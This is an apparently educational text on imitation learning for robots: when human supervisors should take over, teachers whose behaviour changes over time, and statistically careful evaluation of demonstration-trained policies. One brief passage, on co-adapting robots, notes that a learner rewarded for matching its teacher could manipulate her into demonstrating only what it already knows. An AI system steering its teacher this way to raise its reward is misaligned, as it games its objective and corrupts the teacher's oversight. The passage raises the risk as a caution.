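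A human supervisor should decide when to take over if she has time to react and can give a single robot her full attention, because she can catch mistakes that the learner doesn't recognise as mistakes. Short sessions probably help, since both safety and the quality of the data depend on how promptly she reacts. The policy should train on her corrections, but not on the stretches where she didn't intervene unless somebody has checked them or the outcome of the attempt.

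If one person has to look after several robots, or has other work, the learner should ask for help when it is unsure. This works well for tasks in which the robot can stop and wait, such as putting a ring on a peg, but poorly for driving in traffic. The learner will sometimes be confident and wrong, so the person should also watch a random sample of attempts and be able to take over at any time.

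Blending is worth trying when the policy is already roughly right, full manual control is awkward, and a wrong movement does little harm. It needs to be tested to make sure the person can regain control quickly. With BlenDAgger, the robot typically took 0.20 seconds to follow the person's command closely, compared with 0.15 seconds for a full takeover. When the person's and the policy's commands were each given a fixed weight of one half, it took 1.15 seconds, which is too long if the person is trying to keep the gripper away from someone's hand.

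## When the teacher is learning too

Methods for sharing control train on corrections from several rounds as if the teacher stayed the same throughout. But over those rounds, she may learn how to do the task, work out what she wants from it, get used to the controls, or change her demonstrations to suit what the robot seems to have understood.

### Three ways a teacher changes

Li and colleagues described a recorded action as the person's own choice, altered by the recording device. To allow for change, let $n$ count her attempts and write

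$$a_n \sim \phi_n\big(\pi_n(s, m_n)\big)$$

where $\pi_n$ is how she would now do the task, $m_n$ is her picture of what the learner knows, and $\phi_n$ is the effect of the device at her current level of practice. Assuming a fixed teacher means dropping every $n$.

| What changes | Example | Effect on the recordings | What to rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_n$: her knowledge of the task or of her own preferences | She tries several ways of loading a dishwasher | Early actions are experiments | Late actions for cloning; the whole sequence for goal inference |
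| $\phi_n$: her skill with the interface | She overshoots with a new joystick | Early actions miss what she was aiming for | Late actions |
| $m_n$: her picture of the learner | She slows down after the robot copies her wrongly | The same situation gets different actions, depending on what the robot did | Demonstrations in which she simply did the task |

The simplest case is a teacher who is still learning the interface, because her aim stays the same. A clone trained on all her demonstrations averages her early and late errors, as it did with the driver who steered differently by her third week.

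### Ten uses of two machines

Suppose an office has two coffee machines. A new employee uses machine A three times, then machine B seven times, and from then on always uses B. A clone that samples from the record of those ten uses chooses B 70% of the time. A clone that takes her most common action always chooses B, but only because the record is long enough. After five uses, it would still have chosen A, although she had already switched.

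With one fixed set of values, the Boltzmann model fits the same record as a mild preference for B, with $\beta$ times the difference in value equal to $\ln(7/3) = 0.85$. This estimate depends only on how many times she chose each option, but the order of her choices suggests that her odds were not fixed. If they had been, all 120 orders of three As and seven Bs would be equally likely, so the chance that all three As came first would be 1 in 120.

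One fix is to give older choices less weight. If each choice counts 0.8 times as much as the next one, the clone chooses B 89% of the time, and with a factor of 0.5 it does so 99% of the time. But the clone then has less data to learn from. However long the record is, it is equivalent to at most five choices with a factor of 0.8, and at most two with a factor of 0.5.

A may still be the better machine. If A makes a good cup 60% of the time and B 50%, A still has a 0.4³ = 6.4% chance of failing three times in a row. Someone who gives up on A at that point never finds out that it is better, and a learner that copies her current behaviour perfectly will repeat her mistake.

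### Helping someone who is still finding out

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem using a gambling machine with several arms. In each round, the person asks for an arm, but the robot decides which one to pull. Only the person sees the payout, so the robot has to infer from her requests which arm is best.

The problem is easy if she already knows the arms and merely slips now and then. Suppose she asks for the better of two arms 70% of the time, and it pays 0.2 more per pull. A robot that always pulls her most frequent request then loses at most

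$$\frac{0.2}{(\sqrt{0.7}-\sqrt{0.3})^2} = 2.4$$

in expected payout, however long they play. When nobody knows the arms at the start, no strategy can keep the loss bounded on every such machine.

The same robot can fail permanently with a person who is learning. Suppose she knows that arm B pays out half the time, but doesn't know that arm A pays out 60% of the time. She tries A, loses, and asks for B from then on. Once the robot also pulls only B, she gets no further evidence about A. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can avoid this failure if the arm with the best payouts so far is always the one she requests most often. The robot has to try every arm occasionally, at a slowly falling rate, and otherwise pull the arm she has requested most often.

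They also trained robots to help five kinds of simulated learner, with four arms and 50 pulls. The table gives the change in total payout compared with no help:

| How the simulated person learns | Robot with the correct model of her | Robot that assumes she knows the arms but slips |
|---|---|---|
| Usually takes the best arm so far, otherwise a random one | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
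| Takes each arm as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours arms that could still turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal calculation | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Treating learning as random error made the help harmful in four of the five cases. For three of the five learners in a separate test, that assumption left the robot with a worse estimate of the payouts after seeing five choices than before seeing any.

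The most surprising result is in the second row, for the person who stays after a win and switches after a loss. She never settles on the best arm, so on her own she keeps falling further behind at a constant rate. But the robot can infer from each request exactly whether her last pull paid out. With its help, she ended up 3.5 short of always pulling the best arm, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted player. Among the simulated learners, those whose first five choices carried more information about the best arm did better with help (the correlation with the shortfall was −0.82). A teacher who reacts consistently may therefore be easier to help than a more skilful one.

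The robot needs to know how she learns, not only that she is learning. The first learner in the table gained only from a robot trained for her exact way of learning, and robots trained for the other four made her worse off. The arms also never change, and no real people took part. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) adds information about how variable each arm is, but it too presents its setting as a step towards more complex human behaviour.

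### Learning from someone's improvement

Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, use the improvement itself as evidence. An observer watches a novice get better at a task and tries to infer the reward the novice is pursuing. The theory assumes that each new policy $\pi_2$ follows from the previous one, $\pi_1$, by

$$\pi_2(a \mid s) \propto \exp\left(\frac{Q^{\pi_1}(s,a)}{\alpha}\right).$$

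This is the Boltzmann formula with $\alpha$ in place of $1/\beta$, but $Q^{\pi_1}$ is the value of an action if the novice then keeps behaving as before, plus a bonus for staying unpredictable. The novice has to improve on its past behaviour but doesn't have to be close to optimal.

Taking logarithms shows that $\alpha\ln\pi_2(a\mid s)$ equals $Q^{\pi_1}(s,a)$ minus an amount that depends only on the situation. A value is the immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows. Subtracting the second part leaves a reward:

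$$\bar r(s,a) = \alpha \ln \pi_2(a\mid s) + \alpha\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_1(\cdot\mid s')\,\|\,\pi_2(\cdot\mid s'))\big]$$

where $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count less. This can differ from the true reward, but it has the same best policy.

For a single choice such as the coffee machine, there are no later choices, so the second term disappears. If the employee now picks B 95% of the time, the inferred advantage of B is $\alpha\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9\alpha$. Using the pooled 70% would give only $0.85\alpha$.

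In a small grid world, the first policy moved at random and scored −19.7, and the second scored 0.72. An observer that knew both policies exactly recovered a reward whose best policy scored 5.68, the maximum. When the observer had only 1,000 recorded steps from each policy, it outscored the novices for three of the four learning methods they used and scored about the same as them for the fourth.

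Jacq and colleagues then tried four simulated robots, using a scale on which the novice's first observed policy scored 0 and its last scored 1. The observer scored between 1.40 and 1.54 on three of them. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, it scored −0.99, much worse than the novice's first policy. Jacq and colleagues suspect that the novice fell over so often early on that the observer's reward came to favour falling. The three high scores are less impressive than they sound, because the novices stopped early and the observer then practised for two million steps.

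All the novices were algorithms. Later versions make different but still strong assumptions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* assumes that the novice adjusts its policy in the direction that raises its reward fastest. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) needs only recorded behaviour, but assumes that the novice's adjustments are small and that their size is known in advance. A human novice may not fit these assumptions, because she may get tired or try a worse method out of curiosity, and her learning rate is unknown.

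### How a robot's reactions change a demonstration

In the models of Chan and Jacq, the task changes the teacher. Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues (2014), in *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them*, tested whether the learner also changes the teacher. They asked 59 adults with little or no experience with robots to teach a humanoid eight everyday actions, and excluded one who ignored the instructions. Four of the actions had to be done in a particular manner, such as wiping a window, while only the result mattered in the other four, such as hanging up a phone.

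The researchers told participants that the robot would try to copy them, but it wasn't learning. For each action, it followed a script that either reproduced the whole path or moved the object straight to the end point, and repeating the demonstration didn't change what it did. People demonstrated an action 1.56 times on average when the robot copied the path and 2.64 times when it copied only the end point. When the robot copied only the end point of an action whose manner mattered, the average was 2.99. A dataset pooled from these sessions would hold about 1.7 times as many demonstrations of the actions the robot simplified as of those it copied in full.

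The robot's gaze also affected the demonstrations, even the first one of each action, before it had tried to copy anything:

| Robot's gaze | Average length | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the object or looked ahead to its destination | 8.98 s | 0.24 m/s |
| Moved between points at random | 8.89 s | 0.28 m/s |
| Fixed | 6.74 s | 0.32 m/s |

The differences between the first and last rows were statistically significant, but those between the first two were not. People may therefore have slowed down because the head moved, whether or not its movement showed understanding. A clone of the first group's demonstrations would take a third longer than a clone of the last group's, for a reason unrelated to the task.

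### Feedback that tells the teacher something

A robot can use the same channel to show what it has learned. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) had a learner indicate where it expected each object to go just before the teacher placed it. The teacher sorted objects into three bins. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and those in an outer ring in the bin of the same shape.

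Online, 87 people taught a virtual character, first without feedback and then with it. The effect depended on what was wrong with the learner:

- Some learners started out strongly inclined to use the nearest bin for everything. Feedback led people to give more outer-ring examples, and these learners ended up sorting more accurately.
- Some had no such bias. Feedback gave people a more accurate idea of what the learner knew, but made no difference to how well it sorted.
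- Some couldn't perceive shape, so they could never learn the outer-ring rule. With feedback, people gave more examples before they realised this, and the learner's accuracy fell.

The team then tested the biased learner on a real robot that turned its head towards the bin it expected. Nine of the 17 students worked out what the gaze meant, and the robot performed better when they taught with this feedback than without it. The other eight thought that the robot was watching the object or nodding, and feedback brought no such improvement for them. Everyone taught without feedback first, so practice might explain the improvement, but both groups had the same practice. The comparison is helpful, though the groups were tiny and not randomly assigned. The robot also moved its head more slowly when it was less confident, but almost nobody noticed.

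A learner's gaze can change how people teach even when it conveys nothing, as in the experiment by Vollmer and colleagues, but it seems to improve teaching only when people understand it. Telling teachers what the gaze means would be a sensible first step.

### Inferring how someone teaches

If people teach differently, the learner can try to infer the teacher's strategy along with her goal. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, write the joint belief as

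$$b_{t+1}(\theta,\phi) \propto b_t(\theta,\phi)\,\pi(u_t \mid x_t,\theta,\phi)$$

where $\theta$ is what she wants to convey, $\phi$ is now her teaching strategy, and $u_t$ is her action in situation $x_t$.

One of their examples is sorting screws by length. In a simplified version, suppose that "short" means either up to 4 centimetres or up to 8, and that there is one screw of each whole length. The teacher points either to the longest short screw, to mark the boundary, or to any short screw at random. The four combinations of boundary and strategy start out equally likely. If she points to the 4-centimetre screw, the probability of the 4-centimetre boundary rises to 91%, mostly because she may be marking it. If she next points to the 2-centimetre screw, she can't be marking the boundary, so the robot reinterprets her first gesture as a random choice too, and the probability drops to 80%.

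Their tests used only simulated users. In grid worlds, with 100 users for each of nine settings, joint inference lost less reward than assuming that all users favoured nearby high-reward places or that all favoured nearby low-reward ones, which are the two extremes of the range from which the users were drawn. The comparison left out the standard assumption, which lies between those extremes and would have been a harder test.

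The method also assumes that each person's strategy stays constant and doesn't respond to the robot. The behaviour of Vollmer's participants contradicts this. Losey and O'Malley suggest gradually forgetting old evidence or modelling how the strategy changes.

Parekh and Losey (2022), in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, take the second approach. A robot and a person build towers side by side, and the robot earns a reward for matching her tower. A competitive person switches colours when the robot catches up, while a helpful one starts choosing the colours the robot tends to choose. The robot learns to predict her next strategy from her last one and what happened in between, and it allows for changes in how she adapts. Parekh and Losey report that their method earned higher rewards than earlier methods in two studies with people, one using a game of tag and the other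 30 rounds of tower building.

The robot also learns to steer its human partner, for example towards blocks that the robot can reach easily. That suits a shared building task, but it would be risky in teaching, because a learner rewarded for matching its teacher could earn a high reward by getting her to demonstrate only what it already knows.

### How closely teaching and learning are linked

Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, propose a scale for how often the learner updates during teaching:

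| Level | When the learner updates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No coupling | Never | A scripted robot in an experiment |
| Singular | Once, after teaching ends | Behaviour cloning |
| Iterative | Several times, between episodes or parts of the task | DAgger |
| Step | Continuously | None in the studies they reviewed |

Hybrid systems combine levels, as when a robot adjusts its grip continuously but revises its route once a day. Researchers place each system on the scale twice, once by when the model changes and once by when the teacher first sees a sign of change. The teacher is likely to misjudge the learner where the two placements differ.

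Dallas and colleagues applied the scale to 20 papers. In three of them, including Vollmer's, people adapted to robots that were not learning by exaggerating movements, changing their timing and altering their demonstrations. More ways of giving feedback, such as touch or speech, didn't help and could strengthen the false impression that the robot was learning.

A false impression that the robot is learning can still improve the data. In a study by Hou and colleagues, a robot moved to a new position between demonstrations but didn't update its policy until the end. Its teachers came to care more about giving varied examples than people who taught a stationary robot did, and the resulting policy was better. Dallas and colleagues conclude that singular coupling tends to produce repetitive demonstrations because the teacher can't see what is missing. Sena and Howard's novices had a similar problem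 and tended to stop too early without feedback.

The 20 papers came from the 195 references of a single article, and Dallas and colleagues say theirs is not a systematic review. The studies used different robots, tasks and measures, and some levels include only two or three papers. At least one paper looks wrongly placed. They list *RLIF* among the systems in which the teacher's feedback has no lasting effect, although that method trains the learner on the teacher's interventions. The scale is a useful checklist, but the review can't establish that closer coupling causes better teaching.

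### Who should lead

A teacher who knows what the learner lacks can teach quickly. If 1,000 screws are lined up by length, she can mark the boundary between short and long with two examples, the longest short screw and the shortest long one. A learner that asks about one screw at a time needs about ten questions, halving the range each time. But if the learner is sorting by colour, the two examples may teach it nothing, and she won't know unless it shows her how it is sorting.

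Questions from the learner can expose such gaps. In one of the studies that Dallas and colleagues review, a learner that requested particular demonstrations learned faster, and required less mental effort from its teachers, than one that received all its demonstrations first. But teachers lose control of the lesson when the learner asks questions. Huang and colleagues, citing two studies from 2010, say this can leave teachers frustrated and disengaged, so their robot shows its expectations instead of asking questions.

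A reasonable compromise is for the teacher to choose the examples while the learner shows its predictions and saves a few questions for natural breaks. If the teacher is still working out what she wants, the learner should suggest options she hasn't tried and ask about her preferences later. The best robot helpers in one version of Chan's simulations worked in this order, first trying the arms for the person, then watching her choices, and finally acting on them.

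### Keeping track of a changing teacher

Teachers should practise before recording begins. Huang's participants completed a practice task and passed a quiz on the sorting rules before the real teaching started. With a new device, a teacher can keep practising until their times and errors level off. The practice attempts are easy to store under their own label and may be useful for goal inference.

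Each recording needs a time stamp, the teacher's attempt number, the version of the robot learner she was teaching, and what she had just seen the learner do. Without the last two, nobody can later tell whether she slowed down because the task was delicate or because the learner had just made a mistake.

The teacher should also be able to see when the learner last updated, for example "updated after demonstration 40". If it won't update until the evening, she should know that repeating herself this afternoon won't change its behaviour before then. If its movements are scripted, telling her so will save her much wasted effort, unless the experiment is studying the false impression that it is learning.

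Finally, the teacher should repeat about ten reference situations every few sessions. Suppose she grips a mug by the handle in three of ten trials in the first week and nine of ten in the third. If her habits hadn't changed, a difference at least that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

Two variations help identify the cause. If the change disappears when she can't see the learner's reactions, she was adapting to the learner. If it disappears when she does the task with her own hands, she was getting used to the device. If it remains in both cases, she probably does the task differently now, and the early recordings should get less weight or be left out of the cloning data.

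## Testing a policy learned from demonstrations

A team has to test whether its policy can do the task, even if it recorded the teacher carefully. The easiest check is to measure the policy's error on held-out demonstrations, but these contain only situations that the teacher reached.

### Accurate predictions from a robot that doesn't move

In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained four types of policy to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket, using 12 to 200 demonstrations. Cowling measured each policy's error on 25 held-out demonstrations, then ran the policies 930 times on a real arm.

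A diffusion policy had the lowest held-out error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts. In 96% of its attempts, the arm never left its rest position. The held-out demonstrations could not reveal this failure, because the demonstrator eventually moved in every one. The recordings also began with a short wait, and a policy that stays still predicts those frames correctly. When Cowling cut the waits and retrained four of these policies, successes rose from 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70, an improvement that the held-out error did not predict.

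Part of that ranking is an artefact, because Cowling scored some policies further into the future than others. SmolVLA and π0.5, two models pretrained on other data, can be compared more fairly because both were scored over the same 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were 4.98 and 5.11, and they succeeded in 71% and 73% of the attempts in which the arm moved. Over all attempts, SmolVLA succeeded 38% of the time and π0.5 73%. Almost all of that gap came from attempts in which the arm never moved under SmolVLA.

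Held-out error is still useful. Among the attempts in which SmolVLA's arm moved, versions with a lower error succeeded more often (a rank correlation of −0.81). A team can also use the error to tell when further training has stopped helping, as long as it scores the actions the policy outputs. The loss that diffusion policies minimise in training instead measures how well the network repairs deliberately corrupted actions. On held-out data this loss rose severalfold during training, while the output actions became up to 29% more accurate.

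These results come from one task on one arm, in a room dimmer than it was during recording. The diffusion policy that rarely moved did start more often in brighter light, in 16 of 50 attempts compared with 2 of 50 in dim light. Testing on held-out recordings made in the original light couldn't have revealed this sensitivity to lighting either.

### The same gap in driving

Held-out error can also be lower for a worse policy when there are two good ways to act. Suppose a traffic island stands in the road, and the teacher passes two metres to the left of its centre half the time and two metres to the right the other half. A policy that always passes on the right has an average squared error of (0 + 16)/2 = 8, while a policy that drives straight into the island has an error of 4. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists this penalty for valid alternatives as one reason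 why tests on recorded drives give different results from tests in which the policy drives.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results from both types of test for seven driving systems. One measure is the distance between the predicted path and the recorded one, and the other is a score from a simulator in which the system drove and other traffic reacted. UniAD had the smallest path error (0.73) but the second-lowest driving score (37.7), while Hydra-NeXt had a larger path error (0.92) and the highest driving score (65.9). The paper gives a rank correlation of −0.36 between the two measures, but the values in its table give −0.14. With only seven systems, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

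A better way to score a policy on recorded drives is to check whether its predicted path would cause a collision, leave the road or make progress. Among eight systems, the rank correlation between this score and the simulator's driving score was 0.90. But SafeDrive, which did best on the collision and road-keeping checks, fell from third place on the recorded drives to fifth in the simulator. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to cautious driving, since the simulator deducts points for going too slowly. They matched scores from different papers instead of running the systems themselves, so some pairs of scores may not describe exactly the same model.

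A safety-aware score is useful for deciding which systems to test first. It can't replace the test, because it is computed on recorded traffic, which doesn't react to the policy.

### Complete runs without help

The basic test is to have the policy attempt the whole task without help. The team should set the starting arrangements, the time limit and the definition of success beforehand.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute LBM team, 2025) compared two ways of training a two-armed robot. One set of policies learned each task from scratch. The other started from a model pretrained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, which the team then trained further on each task. The team tested the policies in 1,800 real attempts, with 50 for each combination of task, policy and test condition, and in over 47,000 simulated attempts.

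For each starting arrangement, evaluators ran every policy once, in random order and without knowing which was which, before moving on to the next. A change in daylight would then affect all the policies about equally. The evaluators rebuilt each scene by matching the live camera picture to a stored image laid over it. Other staff rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 attempts and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of cases.

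Averaged over tasks, the pretrained policies did better, most clearly in unfamiliar conditions. Of 16 simulated tasks seen in pretraining, they were clearly better on three under normal conditions and on ten after changes to things such as lighting, colours and camera positions. One pretrained policy also showed Cowling's problem. When asked to turn a cup upside down, it didn't move in 89 of 200 simulated attempts under normal conditions.

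Three other tests look for weaknesses that ordinary starts can miss:

- **Disturbed starts.** The evaluator begins some attempts with the gripper closed beside the object, or moves the object once the robot has begun to reach. Positions from earlier failed attempts are especially good starting points, because the policy is known to reach them.
- **Longer tasks.** A robot that puts away one cup 90% of the time should put away four in a row about 66% of the time (0.9⁴) if nothing carries over from one to the next. A much lower figure suggests that it leaves itself worse placed after each cup.
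- **New people.** Someone who supplied no demonstrations should arrange the scene and give the instructions. The original demonstrator may, without meaning to, put things where the robot copes well. For some of its real tasks, the Toyota team had the original demonstrator create the test arrangements, though it also ran tests with unfamiliar objects and on other robot stations.

### How many attempts are enough

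Suppose a policy succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts. The *Wilson interval* gives a range of true success rates that are compatible with this result. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ attempts, it is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. Here $\hat p = 0.9$ and $n = 20$, so the interval is (0.996 ± 0.163)/1.192, or about 70% to 97%. The policy might fail three times in ten or three times in a hundred. More attempts narrow the range slowly:

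| Result | Observed success | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 93% |

Comparing two policies takes more attempts than many people expect. If a rival succeeds in 14 of 20, two equally good policies would show a gap at least that large about 24% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 90% and 70%, a team needs roughly 60 attempts per policy, and for rates of 80% and 70% it needs about 290. The Toyota team warns of a significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise.

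The interval applies only to the trained policy the team tested, under the conditions the team sampled. Twenty attempts from one cup position measure success only at that position. Training again with the same method can produce a noticeably different policy. Four of Cowling's SmolVLA policies, trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different random seeds, got the arm moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten attempts, although their held-out errors differed by about 1%.

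### Robot comparisons in 2026

In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five pretrained robot policies on four robots. For each of 20 tasks, every policy trained on the same 100 demonstrations and then had 25 attempts. Each figure in the table is the average success rate over five tasks, or 125 planned attempts. Evaluators stopped two policies early on one task each for safety, and the missing attempts count as failures.

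| Policy | Low-cost arm | Research arm | Two-armed robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 82.4% | 42.4% | 20.0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 77.6% | 84.0% | 93.6% | 0% |
| MolmoAct2 | 59.2% | 54.4% | 49.6% | 0% |
| G0.5 | 40.0% | 16.0% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 36.8% | 40.8% | 30.4% | 0% |

No policy was best on every robot. On the humanoid, all five policies failed every time, but on average they met 13% to 23% of the tasks' intermediate criteria. The paper misleadingly prints an uncertainty of ±0.0 beside results such as 25 successes out of 25. The Wilson interval for that result is 87% to 100%, and for 0 out of 25 it is 0% to 13%. The demonstrations came from the same robot and place as the tests, so these figures don't show how the policies would do elsewhere.

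The second part of the study covered 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories, where evaluators invented tasks and ran two unnamed systems on each, one after the other. None of the systems had been trained on the task. Over 5,699 comparisons, success fell from 30.7% on tasks that people rated 1 to 4 for difficulty to 0.4% on those rated 9 or 10. On the research arm, π0.5 ranked last of the five robot policies in these comparisons but first after training on the tasks, so choosing a policy for further training from this ranking alone would be a mistake.

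Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether different sites would produce the same ranking. Random halves of the sites put about 85% of pairs of systems in the same order for the research arm and the two-armed robot, but only 59% for the low-cost arm, where chance would give 50%. The study isn't fully independent, because several of its authors helped to build MolmoAct2. Hiding the systems' names from the evaluators limits that problem in the paired comparisons.

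Most teams can't run thousands of attempts. *RoboDojo* (2026) gave each of ten policies ten attempts at each of 18 real tasks. Seven successes in ten attempts gives a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 89% for the success rate, so the totals over 180 attempts are far more informative than the results for single tasks. For comparison, *RoboDojo* also had people with over 1,500 hours of practice do the tasks by controlling the robot remotely. If these experts often fail too, the hardware or the task may be the problem.

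Choosing test conditions based on the results so far can reduce the number of attempts needed. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that this typically saved 20 to 40 of 100 attempts. But attempts chosen this way aren't a random sample, so the simple Wilson interval doesn't apply to their success rate.

### Tasks with several stages

If a task has ten independent stages and each succeeds 95% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Real stages are seldom independent, so the true figure can be much higher or lower.

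The whole task's success rate is higher when failures cluster in the same attempts. Suppose the camera is slightly out of place in one attempt in ten, and each stage then has a 50% chance of success, while every stage works in the other nine attempts. Each stage still succeeds 95% of the time on average, but the whole task succeeds 90% of the time. Retries also help. If the robot can repeat any failed stage once, with the same 95% chance of success, each stage succeeds 99.75% of the time and the whole task 98%.

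A policy's success rate on a whole task is lower when one stage leaves a poor starting point for the next. For example, a robot may pass the grasping stage while holding a mug at an angle that stops it from hanging the mug up. Suppose a task has ten stages, and each succeeds 95% of the time from a tidy start but only 85% of the time after the robot's own previous stage. The whole task then succeeds 0.95 × 0.85⁹ = 22% of the time, while testing each stage separately from a tidy start would suggest 0.95¹⁰ = 60%.

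The calculation that always holds is

$$P(\text{success}) = \prod_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{stage } i \text{ succeeds} \mid \text{all earlier stages succeeded})$$

but measuring those probabilities requires complete runs. The runs then also show where the policy gets stuck. When Nguyen and colleagues tested closing a laptop, G0.5 touched and began to lower the lid in all 25 attempts, but 24 of them ended before it was half closed. MolmoAct2 nearly closed the lid in 24 attempts and finished the job in seven. Both need work, but on different parts of the movement.

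### Who earned the success

When a person can step in, success depends on both the person and the policy. Gao and colleagues define autonomy by how much a policy relies on human assistance to do the task, recover and continue. To measure autonomy, a team should count takeovers, record the share of time under human control, and test the policy without help.

In this invented example, a robot loads a dish rack. The same operator supervises a version from March and one from May, with 100 attempts in each type of test:

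| Measure | March | May |
|---|---|---|
| Success with the operator allowed to help | 70% | 90% |
| Takeovers per attempt | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Time under human control | 8% | 21% |
| Success with help withdrawn | 45% | 45% |

Reporting only the first row would make the new policy look 20 points better. Let $q$ be the unaided success rate and $r$ the share of otherwise failing attempts that the operator rescues. If she never spoils a good attempt, joint success is $q + (1-q)r$. With $q = 0.45$ for both policies, her rescue rate rose from 45% to 82%. She got better at helping, but the tests show no improvement in the policy, although they can't rule out a small one because each 45% has an interval of 36% to 55%.

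Takeover counts can't replace the last row, because they also fall when the operator becomes more tolerant or less attentive. The success rate in the attempts she leaves alone can't replace it either, because she leaves alone the ones that are going well. In May she might leave 40 attempts alone and see all 40 succeed, a 100% success rate for a policy that succeeds in 45% of attempts by itself.

Testers can fairly compare the policy with and without help by tossing a coin before each attempt to decide whether the operator may step in. When she may not, she can still stop a dangerous attempt, but it counts as a failure, as it did for Nguyen and colleagues. Repeating both conditions with an operator who supplied no training data shows whether the combined result of robot and operator depends on one person's skill at rescuing this robot.

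### Finding the cause of a failure

A success rate doesn't tell a team what to fix. These tests each change one thing and leave the policy as it is, unless the table says otherwise:

| Symptom | Likely causes | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| The robot drifts steadily off its path | A badly aligned camera or arm; small errors that the policy doesn't correct | Start from several distances on both sides of the path. If all runs settle on the same wrong line, check the alignment. If the gap keeps growing, the policy isn't correcting its errors. |
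| It keeps braking, or never starts | Latching onto past actions; idle frames in the recordings; an unfamiliar scene | Hold the image fixed and change only the past actions in the input. If the output follows them, the policy is latching. Otherwise, restore the recording conditions, then retrain without the idle frames. |
| It hesitates between two valid routes | Conflicting demonstrations; a pause copied from the teacher | Block one route. If the robot now moves smoothly, the routes were in conflict. If it still waits, look for pauses at that point in the recordings. |
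| It fails after a disturbance | No way back; no recovery examples; a plan or memory left over from before the disturbance | Have the teacher take over from the same position. If she succeeds, restart the policy there with its memory cleared. If it now succeeds too, the old plan or memory was the problem. If it fails, it probably needs recovery examples. |
| It works only with one operator | Her takeovers; the way she arranges the scene or words the instructions | Withdraw help while she still sets up the attempts, then have a new person set them up. A drop at the first step points to the takeovers, and a drop at the second to the setup. |

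Ten attempts with the change and ten without are enough to confirm a large effect, such as a rise from two successes to nine. A rise from five to eight would occur too often by chance to show that the change helped.
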